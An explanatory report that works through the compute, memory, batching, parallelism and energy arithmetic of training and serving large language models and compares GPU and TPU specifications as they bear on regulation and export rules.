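# Computing and Energy Needs of AI Training and Inference, and What They Mean for Regulation

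## Training, inference and the units used to measure them

An AI language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, and inference runs the trained model to produce outputs without changing the weights. Both use much the same chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), but they place different demands on the chips' arithmetic, their memory and the network connecting them.

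A law, export rule or treaty that treats training and inference differently needs to regulate a quantity that an inspector can count or read off a specification, because examining a chip does not reveal what its operator uses it for. Candidates include the number of operations in a training run, the rated speed of a chip and the bandwidth of the network that connects chips.

### One token in training

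Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the sentence "The kettle is boiling", for example, software replaces the token "is" with a list of numbers, which passes through the model's layers in order. Each layer multiplies the list by large tables of weights and, in a step called attention, blends in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token that could come next. This whole computation is called the forward pass, and the intermediate lists are called activations.

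Inference stops after the forward pass. In training, the text already contains the next token, "boiling", so the software can compute a loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct token shrinks. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for each weight, meaning how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It needs the activations from the forward pass, so the chips have to keep them in memory or recompute some of them. Finally, a part of the training software called the optimiser uses the gradients to adjust each weight. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open-source book on training with GPU clusters, also divides a training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update.

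Training updates a model's weights once per batch of tokens, rather than after every token. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* puts the usual batch size for recent language models at 4 to 60 million tokens. Llama 1, an early model from Meta, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with a batch size of about 4 million, which works out to about 350,000 updates. When many chips share a batch, they have to pool their gradients before each update. They also have to store the gradients, the optimiser's running averages and usually a high-precision copy of the weights, none of which inference needs.

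### One chat request

Suppose a user sends a trained model a prompt of 1,000 tokens and gets an answer of 300. In the first phase, called prefill, the chips process the whole prompt in a single parallel forward pass, which yields the first token of the answer. The other 299 tokens are generated one at a time in a second phase, called decode, and each takes a separate forward pass because it depends on the token before it.

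At each decode step, attention uses two sets of intermediate results, called keys and values, from every earlier token. Recomputing them each time would waste a lot of computation, so the software saves them in the KV cache. The cache grows by one entry with every token of the conversation.

*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, treats prefill and decode as separate tasks because they differ in how often a chip reuses the weights it reads from memory. During prefill, the chip reads a weight and applies it to 1,000 tokens. The arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so the work is compute-bound, and faster arithmetic units would finish it sooner. During decode with a single user, the chip reads the same weight and applies it to one token. This work is memory-bound, and the arithmetic units stand idle while the weights arrive (*AI Hardware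 Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026). Training is like prefill in this respect because it applies each weight to a very large number of tokens at once.

Operators solve part of the problem by decoding for many users together, so that one reading of the weights serves the whole batch. In serving, batch size means the number of requests a chip processes together, which differs from its meaning in training. Each request has its own KV cache, so batching does not reduce the cache reads, which stay memory-bound at any batch size.

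Larger batches also make each user wait longer. How To Scale Your Model describes this delay, or latency, as a concern that training does not have. Only throughput, the total number of tokens processed per second, matters in training. A chat service also has to limit the time before the first token appears and the gap between tokens, and it may run its chips well below capacity to do so.

### Where inference occurs in a model's life

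A model's life has four stages for present purposes: experiments, pretraining, reinforcement-learning training and serving. They do not fall neatly into training and inference.

Developers begin with experiments and continue them throughout a model's development. They train trial models, run them on tests and discard most of them, so this stage involves both training and inference. Experiments also use a lot of computing. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. A count of the operations in a final run therefore leaves out most of the computing that went into the model.

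Pretraining is the long stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. Its forward passes resemble prefill, but a backward pass and an update to the model's weights follow them, so pretraining itself involves no inference.

In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model generates answers to set problems, a program or another model scores them, and the optimiser uses the scores to update the weights. The weights stay fixed while the model generates answers, and the chips run prefill and decode as they would for a paying customer. Someone who could see only that part of the work could reasonably label it inference, although its purpose is training.

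Serving, the last stage, consists entirely of inference. It includes both chatbots and agents. Agents carry out longer tasks than chatbots and take in and produce far more tokens per request.

### Operations and the hardware that performs them

The basic unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Total computing is measured in FLOP, and its rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Ostrovsky puts the training of a recent frontier model at around 10²⁶ FLOP and a chatbot's reply at roughly 10¹⁴, so a trillion replies would take about as much computing as one training run.

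*How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a modern GPU as a set of cores that specialise in multiplying matrices, connected to a block of fast memory. NVIDIA lists a peak speed of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit format BF16 for its Rubin GPU, which is in full production in late 2026. At that speed, a single Rubin would take about 800 years to complete the training run and a fortieth of a second to produce the reply.

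No real job runs at peak FLOP/s. Utilisation, or MFU (model FLOP/s utilisation), is the share of the peak that goes into the model's own arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the 800 years become 2,000. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* distinguishes MFU from a second measure that also counts the work of recomputing activations to save memory. This second measure will be higher for the same run, so two reports of "utilisation" may not be comparable.

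High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the arithmetic units in the same package and holds the weights and, during inference, the KV cache. A Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM and can read 19.2 terabytes per second from it. Dividing the chip's peak arithmetic rate by this reading rate gives about 208 operations per byte. A workload is memory-bound on this chip if it does fewer operations than that per byte fetched, and compute-bound if it does more.

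Large models need more than one chip. *Understanding Multi-GPU Topologies Within a Single Host* (2026) defines an NVLink domain as a group of GPUs that NVIDIA's NVLink connects directly, so that each can access the others' memory, though the memories remain physically separate. A domain may be as small as two GPUs joined by a bridge. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, it is a full rack of 72 GPUs, each with 3 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth.

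Outside the rack, GPUs communicate over the ordinary data-centre network, where each GPU's share of the bandwidth falls to 0.45 terabytes per second. Bandwidth therefore drops by a factor of six or seven at each step, from HBM to NVLink and from NVLink to the network. According to NVIDIA, the data-centre network can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs and is critical for large training jobs that split the data among chips. These jobs have to pool gradients at every update. A model that fits inside one NVLink domain can answer users with much less traffic over the data-centre network.

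### How a number uses its bits

The peak speed of a chip depends on the format of the numbers it multiplies. A floating-point number works like scientific notation. In 6.02 × 10²³, the 23 gives the size and the 6.02 gives the digits. Floating-point formats use powers of two instead of ten, with one bit for the sign, some for the exponent and the rest for the digits, called the mantissa. More exponent bits widen the range of sizes a format can represent, and more mantissa bits increase its precision by placing the available values closer together.

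For ordinary values the rule is

value = ± 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^m)

where E and M are the exponent and mantissa fields read as whole numbers, m is the number of mantissa bits, and the bias is a constant that allows for negative exponents. In the 8-bit format E4M3, which has four exponent bits, three mantissa bits and a bias of 7, the largest value has E = 15 and M = 6. That gives 2⁸ × 1.75, or 448.

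The floating-point layouts below come from *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, except for FP4, which comes from an industry standard, *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023). The INT8 row shows an ordinary 8-bit integer. The standard's own INT8 divides that integer by 64, so its largest value is 1 63/64 instead of 127.

| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value |
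|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 448 |
| INT8 | 8 | none | none (sign and 7 integer bits) | 127 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits per number but divide them differently between range and precision. BF16 keeps the full range of FP32 but is less precise. Training tends to need that range because gradients are often tiny, and FP16 can round them to zero unless the software scales them up first. BF16 has become the usual choice for most of the arithmetic in training.

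*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) recommends two 8-bit formats, E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2, which has a wider range, for gradients. Inference has no gradients, so it can use E4M3 alone. Both formats are coarse, with only seven values between 1 and 2 in E4M3 and three in E5M2.

INT8 has no exponent, so its values are evenly spaced. FP4 can represent only 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, so software has to store a separate scale factor for each group of numbers.

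Quantisation means storing a model's numbers, or computing with them, in fewer bits than were used in training. A weight takes two bytes in BF16, one in FP8 or INT8 and half a byte in FP4. Halving the bytes per weight speeds up memory-bound decode because the chip spends roughly half as long reading weights.

### Power, energy and what the meter covers

Power is the rate of energy use. Energy is measured in joules, and one watt of power is one joule per second. A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site can support 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which works out to 2,500 watts of site power per GPU. In a day at full load, the site would use 2,400 megawatt-hours, the same energy a 10-megawatt site would use in ten days at full load. A grid connection limits how much power a site can draw, but the amount of computing the site does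 is more closely tied to the energy it uses.

Any energy figure also depends on which equipment it includes. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, the ordinary processors and memory in the same servers 0.06, idle machines on standby 0.02, and cooling and other building overhead 0.02. The full figure is therefore about 1.7 times the chip energy. A narrower method of the kind common in earlier studies gave only 0.10 watt-hours, partly because it sampled busier machines.

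Chips account for 58% of energy use in Google's figures. Ostrovsky puts their share at less than half for AI data centres in general, so one operator's ratio cannot be used to convert chip energy to facility energy everywhere.

The usual measure of building overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole facility divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an industry average of 1.52, with new large sites at 1.3 or lower. Google's breakdown implies a PUE of roughly 1.09 for its prompts. PUE does not show how energy is divided within the computing equipment, so multiplying a chip's energy by PUE leaves out the energy used by ordinary processors, memory and idle machines.

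Energy per token, the measure that later comparisons rely on most, is joules divided by tokens processed or produced. It depends on all of these choices, as do figures per request. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot is more than twice Google's figure, but it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

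## What the arithmetic predicts for operations, memory and batch size

A few facts about a model's design are enough to estimate how many operations it needs, how much memory it takes up and how many requests a chip should serve at once. The most important is the number of parameters, also called weights.

The running example below is a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, trained on 15 trillion tokens. It is dense, meaning that every token passes through all of its weights. Its dimensions are those of Meta's Llama 3 70B, as listed in How To Scale Your Model. Most of the examples use NVIDIA's H100, a GPU that is older than the Rubin but the source of much of the published evidence. It has 80 gigabytes of HBM, reads 3.35 terabytes per second from it, and peaks at 989.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s in BF16.

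### Six operations per parameter in training, two in inference

In a forward pass, the chip multiplies each weight by one number from the token's list and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token.

The backward pass costs twice as much. Suppose A holds the activations entering a layer, B holds the layer's weights, and C = AB is the output. If L is the loss, the software has to compute two gradients:

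∂L/∂B = Aᵀ (∂L/∂C)  and  ∂L/∂A = (∂L/∂C) Bᵀ

The optimiser uses the gradient on the left to adjust the weights, and the layer before uses the one on the right to compute its own gradients. Each is a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4N FLOP per token and training takes 6N. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the full derivation. Epoch AI also puts the ratio of backward to forward work at 2:1 for large batches, except in the first layer, which has no earlier layer to pass a gradient to. With very small batches the ratio rises to 3:1, because the weight update becomes a noticeable share of the work. Pretraining batches contain millions of tokens, so the update adds little to the total.

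For the example model, training takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. MaxText's *Performance metrics*, from the documentation of an open-source training program, gives the formula for turning the first figure into time:

training time = FLOP / (utilisation × number of chips × peak FLOP/s)

At 40% utilisation the run needs about 4.4 million H100-hours, or 18 days on 10,000 chips.

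The rule leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, because that work involves no weights. How To Scale Your Model estimates the extra share at T/8D, where T is the length of each training text in tokens and D is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. D is 8,192 in the example, so attention adds about 12% for texts of 8,192 tokens and doubles the total at about 65,000. Some programs halve this term because each token attends only to earlier ones. MaxText warns that this difference can also make utilisation figures hard to compare.

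The layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. For calculating operations, N should therefore count only the active parameters, meaning those a token passes through. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, tested one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of its 128 experts per token and activates 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters. Its inference takes about 6.6 × 10⁹ FLOP per token. Using the total parameter count would overstate this about ninefold.

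Choosing the wrong coefficient is another easy mistake. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) estimates the energy of inference with 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which is the training figure. It fits other parts of the estimate to measured energy, so the totals may still be about right, but the share it assigns to arithmetic is three times too high.

### When serving overtakes the training run

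Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add the two rules together to get a model's lifetime computing:

total FLOP = 6N × (training tokens) + 2N × (inference tokens)

The two terms are equal when the model has processed three times as many tokens in service as in training. N cancels out, so this holds for models of any size. In the example, that is 45 trillion tokens, counting both prompts and answers. A service handling a billion requests a day, each with a 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer, would reach that total in about five weeks.

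A developer can partly choose how total computing divides between training and use. A smaller model can match a larger one if it trains on more data, and it then takes less computing to run. Sardana and colleagues consider a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data gives the same quality for 28% less computing overall. By the 6N rule, the training run takes about 29% more computing, while each token served takes 55% less.

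The example model went far in this direction. It was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter, when around 20 would have made the best use of the training budget alone. Two equally capable models can therefore have quite different training FLOP, depending partly on how much use their developers expected. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and found that their formula tends to overstate the benefit of extra data at extreme ratios, though quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

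### Memory for training

The usual accounting comes from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing the memory used in training. It assumes mixed precision, in which most of the arithmetic uses 16 bits and the optimiser uses 32. It also assumes the optimiser Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemises the bytes per parameter:

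- 2 for the 16-bit weight
- 2 for its gradient
- 4 for a 32-bit master copy of the weight
- 8 for Adam's two averages, at 4 bytes each

The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.12 terabytes for the example, which would fill the memory of fourteen H100s. The master copy is needed because single updates are often too small to change a BF16 weight. BF16 values between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 would leave it unchanged, even if repeated thousands of times.

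Sixteen bytes per parameter is a convention, and newer methods need much less. *MegaTrain* (2026) leaves out the master copy and counts a minimum of 12. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes storing Adam's averages in BF16, which also brings the total to 12. It also notes that training in FP8 or FP4 conventionally adds a third copy of the weights, so lower-precision arithmetic does not necessarily save memory. *FlashOptim* (2026) cut weight memory by 50% and optimiser memory by 60% when fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model. Muon, a newer optimiser, keeps one running average instead of two. *BitSparse* (2026) calculates that Muon needs only 4 bytes per parameter if everything is in BF16 and each gradient is used and discarded as soon as it is ready.

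| Use | Bytes per parameter | Example model |
|---|---|---|
| Training, mixed precision with Adam | 16 | 1.12 TB |
| Training, Adam without the master copy | 12 | 840 GB |
| Training, Muon in BF16, gradients discarded at once | 4 | 280 GB |
| Serving, 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| Serving, 8-bit weights | 1 | 70 GB |
| Serving, 4-bit weights | 0.5 | 35 GB |

Training a model usually takes eight times as much memory as serving it in 16 bits, but it can take only twice as much. An inspector therefore could not infer from a machine's memory alone that it was too small to train a given model.

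Activations take additional memory, which grows with batch size. At large batch sizes they can take up nearly all the memory, according to *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026). *How To Scale Your Model* counts roughly 20 intermediate lists per layer. In the example, a batch of 4 million tokens would produce about 105 terabytes of activations in BF16. Keeping only one list per layer reduces that to about 5 terabytes, but the chips have to redo most of the forward pass to recover the rest. This takes up to 2N more FLOP per token, so the chips could perform up to 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations in a run that counts as 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the 6N rule.

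### Memory for serving

One copy of the weights is enough for inference. The chips can discard activations as they go, and for the example an 8,000-token prompt needs only about 130 megabytes per list. The other large item is the KV cache:

KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for keys and values. Attention uses several heads in parallel, each of which captures different relationships between tokens. The example has 64 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so eight query heads share each set. This arrangement, called grouped-query attention, makes the cache eight times smaller than if every head had its own set. With 80 layers, heads of size 128 and two bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes.

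The cache for a 1,300-token conversation takes up 0.43 gigabytes. For a 128,000-token conversation it takes up 42 gigabytes, more than the model's weights do when stored in 4 bits. With 8-bit weights, a single H100 has 10 gigabytes left for the cache, enough for 23 of the 1,300-token conversations. With 4-bit weights, it has room for about 105, or slightly fewer once the scale factors are included.

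The memory a cache needs depends as much on the model's design as on the model's size. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates 0.82 megabytes per token for Llama 2 13B, an older model without shared heads. DeepSeek-V2, which stores its keys and values in compressed form, needs 0.07 megabytes per token. Memory use also depends on the software that manages the cache. According to measurements Singh cites, programs that reserve space for the longest possible conversation waste 60 to 80% of the cache memory, while programs that allocate it in small blocks waste less than 4%.

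### The roofline and the crossover batch size

The roofline model estimates how fast a chip can do a job from the job's arithmetic intensity, meaning the number of operations per byte read from memory:

achievable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph, speed rises with arithmetic intensity and then flattens at the peak, like a roofline. The corner for an H100 in BF16 is at 989.5 / 3.35, or about 295 FLOP per byte.

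In one decode step with a batch of b requests, the chip performs 2Nb operations. It reads every weight once, which is N × w bytes if each weight takes w bytes. The intensity is therefore 2b/w. A single request in BF16 has an intensity of 1 and can use only 1/295 of the chip's arithmetic. Setting 2b/w equal to the corner of the roofline gives the batch size at which the weights stop being the bottleneck:

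crossover batch = (w / 2) × (peak FLOP/s ÷ memory bandwidth)

| Weights | Arithmetic | Crossover batch on an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | BF16 | 295 |
| FP8 | FP8 | 295 |
| 8-bit | BF16 | 148 |
| 4-bit | BF16 | 74 |

Moving both weights and arithmetic to FP8 doesn't change the crossover, because reading the weights and doing the arithmetic each take half as long. *How fast can an LLM go?* also gives 295 for one-byte weights with FP8 arithmetic. If only the weights shrink, reading them takes less time but the arithmetic doesn't, so the crossover comes at a smaller batch size. *How To Scale Your Model* finds the same pattern for Google's TPU v5e chip, with crossovers of 240, 240 and 120 for the first three rows. The crossover on a Rubin in BF16 is 208.

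The size of the model cancels out again, but only for dense models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, each expert receives on average one token in 16, so the batch has to be 16 times larger, about 4,700 requests, before the experts' weights are reused enough. For this reason, *Transformer Inference*, a set of study notes, describes mixture-of-experts models as cheap to train but awkward to serve.

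Prefill passes the crossover with any prompt longer than about 295 tokens, and training batches are far beyond it. Decode is the only one of the three for which passing it depends on how many people are using the service.

The effect on speed is large. Take a server with eight H100s, which together have 640 gigabytes of memory and read 26.8 terabytes per second. The example's weights in BF16 leave 500 gigabytes for the cache. How To Scale Your Model estimates the shortest possible decode step as the time to read the cache plus either the time to read the weights or the time to do the arithmetic, whichever is longer. Applied to this server, the estimate gives:

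| Tokens per conversation | Batch | Cache reading | Weights or arithmetic | Whole step | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 1 | 0.02 ms | 5.2 ms | 5.2 ms | 190 |
| 1,300 | 295 | 4.7 ms | 5.2 ms | 9.9 ms | 29,800 |
| 1,300 | 1,173 (memory full) | 18.6 ms | 20.7 ms | 39.4 ms | 29,800 |
| 8,000 | 190 (memory full) | 18.6 ms | 5.2 ms | 23.8 ms | 8,000 |
| 128,000 | 11 (memory full) | 17.2 ms | 5.2 ms | 22.4 ms | 490 |

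Increasing the batch from one request to 295 raises output more than 150-fold, while each user waits about twice as long per token. Quadrupling the batch from there makes users wait longer without raising output.

This makes it hard to convert operations into chip-hours for inference. A request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP however the operator runs it. On the server above, prefill takes 18 milliseconds. Decoding takes a further 1.6 seconds if the request runs alone, but in a batch of 295 the request's share of the decoding time is only 10 milliseconds. Serving 45 trillion tokens in such requests would take as many FLOP as the training run. Even at the hardware's rated speeds, this would take about 2 million H100-hours in large batches and 120 million one request at a time. The training run takes 4.4 million H100-hours at a realistic 40% utilisation.

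### Why long contexts keep decode memory-bound

The last two rows of the table show that a larger batch does not change the ratio of operations to bytes in cache reading, because each conversation has its own cache. In the example, eight heads share each two-byte stored number, and each head does one multiplication and one addition with it. That is 16 operations for every two bytes, or 8 FLOP per byte, compared with the 295 needed to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy.

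Whether this matters depends on the cache's size relative to the weights. Singh calculates the conversation length at which a decode step reads as many bytes of cache as of weights. For the example model, it is 427,000 tokens with a batch of 1, 13,400 with a batch of 32, and 1,700 with a batch of 256. At the crossover batch of 295, where the weights would become compute-bound, it is only about 1,450, so the cache would become the new bottleneck for almost any conversation. Singh finds that at 128,000 tokens, no batch size raises the overall intensity above 11.3 FLOP per byte. *SLIM* (2026) also notes several studies in which cache reading was the main bottleneck at large batch sizes.

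Long conversations also fill the memory long before the batch size approaches 295, as with the limit of 11 in the table. Storing the cache in fewer bits saves both space and reading time. But even a 2-bit cache would reach only 64 FLOP per byte, and Singh reports that quality declines faster below 4 bits with simple methods. Developers can instead restrict some layers to recent tokens or share one cache between layers, though sharing saves space but not reading time.

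Reasoning models and agents produce long contexts, so their decoding tends to be memory-bound on any current chip. The same applies to the answers a model generates during reinforcement-learning training.

### Splitting the work across chips

Storing the example's training state takes at least 14 H100s, and finishing training in a reasonable time takes thousands. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) names four main ways to divide the work.

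**Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. In training, the groups combine their gradients once per update. *ZeRO* introduced a variation in which the groups also divide the training state among themselves and fetch the parts they need.

**Tensor parallelism** splits the weight tables inside each layer across chips. Each chip computes part of the layer's output for the same tokens, and the chips must combine their parts before continuing, usually twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

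**Pipeline parallelism** assigns consecutive layers to different chips, which pass activations along like an assembly line. Later chips sit idle when a batch starts, and earlier ones sit idle as it finishes.

**Expert parallelism** places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Tokens travel to their experts and back in each such layer.

Tensor, data and pipeline parallelism send very different amounts of data between chips. Suppose the example trains on 4,096 H100s as 128 copies of 32 chips, each copy with four pipeline stages of eight chips and tensor parallelism within each stage. Nebius' *Leveraging high-speed, rack-scale GPU interconnect with NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* describes the same eight-by-four division for a 340-billion-parameter model. With a batch of 4.2 million tokens, in texts of 8,192 tokens, one update takes about 1.1 seconds at 40% utilisation. *Placement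 Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* gives a formula in which each chip sends slightly less than twice the amount of data it holds when data is combined across chips. Per update, each chip then sends about 75 gigabytes for tensor parallelism and 9 for data parallelism, while a whole group of eight sends about 1 gigabyte to its neighbours in the pipeline.

An H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second over NVLink but only about 50 over the network outside its server. The tensor traffic takes 0.17 seconds on NVLink but would take 1.5 seconds on the network. That is longer than the update itself, and the chips would spend much of that time waiting. The data-parallel traffic takes 0.17 seconds on the network, and most of it can overlap with the backward pass. In training, therefore, tensor parallelism needs an NVLink domain, while data and pipeline parallelism can work between servers. The hardware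 seller RDP says that expert parallelism must also stay inside the domain, because it also communicates in every layer. The software will still run on a slower network, but with more waiting.

Data parallelism alone cannot spread a training run across an unlimited number of GPUs. According to *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling*, each H100 needs roughly 2,500 tokens of every batch to keep its network link from becoming the bottleneck. A batch of 4.2 million tokens would therefore support about 1,700 GPUs, which is one reason large runs combine several forms of parallelism.

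In serving, prefill can use nearly all of the same methods. For decode, *How To Scale Your Model* rules out fetching weights from other chips as in *ZeRO*, because a fetched weight serves only one token per request, compared with thousands of tokens in training, and the network is far too slow for that. Tensor parallelism is the main option for a dense model. It still benefits from NVLink, partly because the delay of each exchange matters even when little data moves. In a single-request step, the eight chips of the server above combine their results 160 times but exchange only a few megabytes in all. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* gives a fixed delay of 30 microseconds per exchange on an eight-H100 machine, regardless of data size. The total delay is 4.8 milliseconds, almost as long as reading the weights takes.

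Sources disagree on how useful pipeline parallelism is in serving. Epoch AI considers it useful only for fitting a large model into memory. A pipeline has to split its batch into smaller pieces to keep every stage busy, so separate copies of the model would usually do better. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, an interview with a chip designer, adds that pipelining has limited value when the KV cache takes up most of the memory. Wang and colleagues found that decode ran better with pipeline than with tensor parallelism. Their server had four GPUs with NVLink only between pairs, so tensor parallelism across all four had to use a much slower connection. Their result is probably due more to that server's connections than to anything general about decode.

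Once a copy of the model fits in one NVLink domain, an operator can add capacity by running more copies, which put little traffic on the network between servers. Many operators, however, run prefill and decode on separate servers because the two suit different chip arrangements. They then have to send each KV cache over the network from the prefill servers to the decode servers. For a 1,000-token prompt to the example model, the cache is about 0.33 gigabytes.

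### What the arithmetic leaves out

All of these results depend on how close real chips come to their rated speeds. Chips fall short especially when many work together, according to EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models. The example assumes 40% utilisation. At 30% the same run would take 5.9 million H100-hours, and at 50% it would take 3.5 million. Neither figure includes failed runs, restarts or earlier experiments.

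For serving, even the number of operations is less certain than the 2N rule implies. If many requests begin with the same instructions, the software can reuse that part of the KV cache, so those tokens need hardly any new arithmetic. Speculative decoding, by contrast, adds operations. A small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, which can double the speed, according to Epoch AI. But the large model also processes drafted tokens that it rejects, so it performs more than 2N operations for each token the user receives. An estimate based on the tokens a company bills for could therefore be too high or too low.

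Energy is even harder to derive from a count of operations. For an H100, Vartziotis and colleagues use 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit read from HBM. At the first rate, the arithmetic in the example's training run would use about 910 megawatt-hours. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 700 watts, and at that power the run's 4.4 million GPU-hours would use about 3,100 megawatt-hours. Arithmetic would account for less than a third of that total, with the rest going to memory, communication and the power the chip draws regardless of workload.

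With the same coefficients, decoding one request at a time would take about 13 joules per token, nearly all of it to read weights. Decoding in a batch of 295 would take about 0.16 joules per token, an 80-fold saving. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured three- to fivefold savings over a different range of batch sizes.

Chung and colleagues divide a chip's power into a dynamic part, which rises with activity, and a static part, which the chip draws whenever it is on. If a job keeps only 60% of the arithmetic units busy, the chip still draws static power for the whole run. A GPU also draws static power while it waits for memory, for an ordinary processor to prepare its input, or for a slower GPU in its group. A server that waits overnight for requests performs almost no operations but still uses energy, which none of the formulas above include.

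## What chip specifications show, and how export rules use them

Chip makers publish the peak speed, memory and link bandwidth of their products, so a regulator can check these specifications without knowing how a buyer will use the chip. US export controls rely on them for that reason. The specifications also show how much training and inference chip designs have diverged.

### The published figures

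Makers state chip speed in different ways. NVIDIA often lists speeds "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because half of the weights in every small group are zero. A model without that pattern runs at the dense speed, which is usually half as high. For example, NVIDIA's page for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, and the dense figure is 989.5 trillion. The page for the NVIDIA B200 lists 36,000 trillion FLOP/s for a board of eight GPUs. Dividing by eight for the GPUs and by two for sparsity gives a dense speed of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s per GPU.

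The table shows dense speeds per chip in trillions of operations per second. Link speeds are the sum of both directions. "n.p." means the maker does not publish the figure on its specification pages, and a dash means the chip has no fast mode for that format. The TPUs (tensor processing units) are Google's own AI chips.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | INT8 | FP4 | HBM (GB) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (TB/s) | Largest fast-linked group | Rated power (W) |
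|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 | 1,979 | 1,979 | – | 80 | 3.35 | 0.9 | 8 | 700 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 1,979 | 1,979 | – | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 8 | 700 |
| H20 (reported) | 148 | 296 | 296 | – | 96 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 8 | 400 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 180 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 8, or 72 in a rack | 1,000 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 250 | 35,000 | 288 | 19.2 | 3.0 | 72 | n.p. |
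| TPU 8t | n.p. | n.p. | n.p. | 12,600 | 216 | 6.5 | n.p. | 9,600 | n.p. |
| TPU 8i | n.p. | n.p. | n.p. | 10,100 | 288 | 8.6 | n.p. | 1,152 | n.p. |

The figures come from the makers' own pages, except those for the H20, a chip that NVIDIA made for China. The H20 row uses figures that have circulated in the trade press since 2023. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the Google figures. The only link-speed information it gives is that the TPU 8t has twice the bandwidth of its predecessor. The analyst firm NAND Research lists 19.2 terabits (2.4 terabytes) per second for the TPU 8i.

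A chipmaker's own documents can give different specifications for the same chip. NVIDIA's page for the Vera Rubin rack gives the memory bandwidth and link speed shown here, but the company's June 2026 datasheet lists 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a link speed of 3.6 terabytes per second for the same GPU, with both figures marked preliminary. The research firm SemiAnalysis had expected early chips to ship with a memory bandwidth of about 20 terabytes per second, because memory suppliers were struggling to reach NVIDIA's target. A legal limit of 21 terabytes per second on memory bandwidth would apply to the Rubin according to only one of the two NVIDIA documents.

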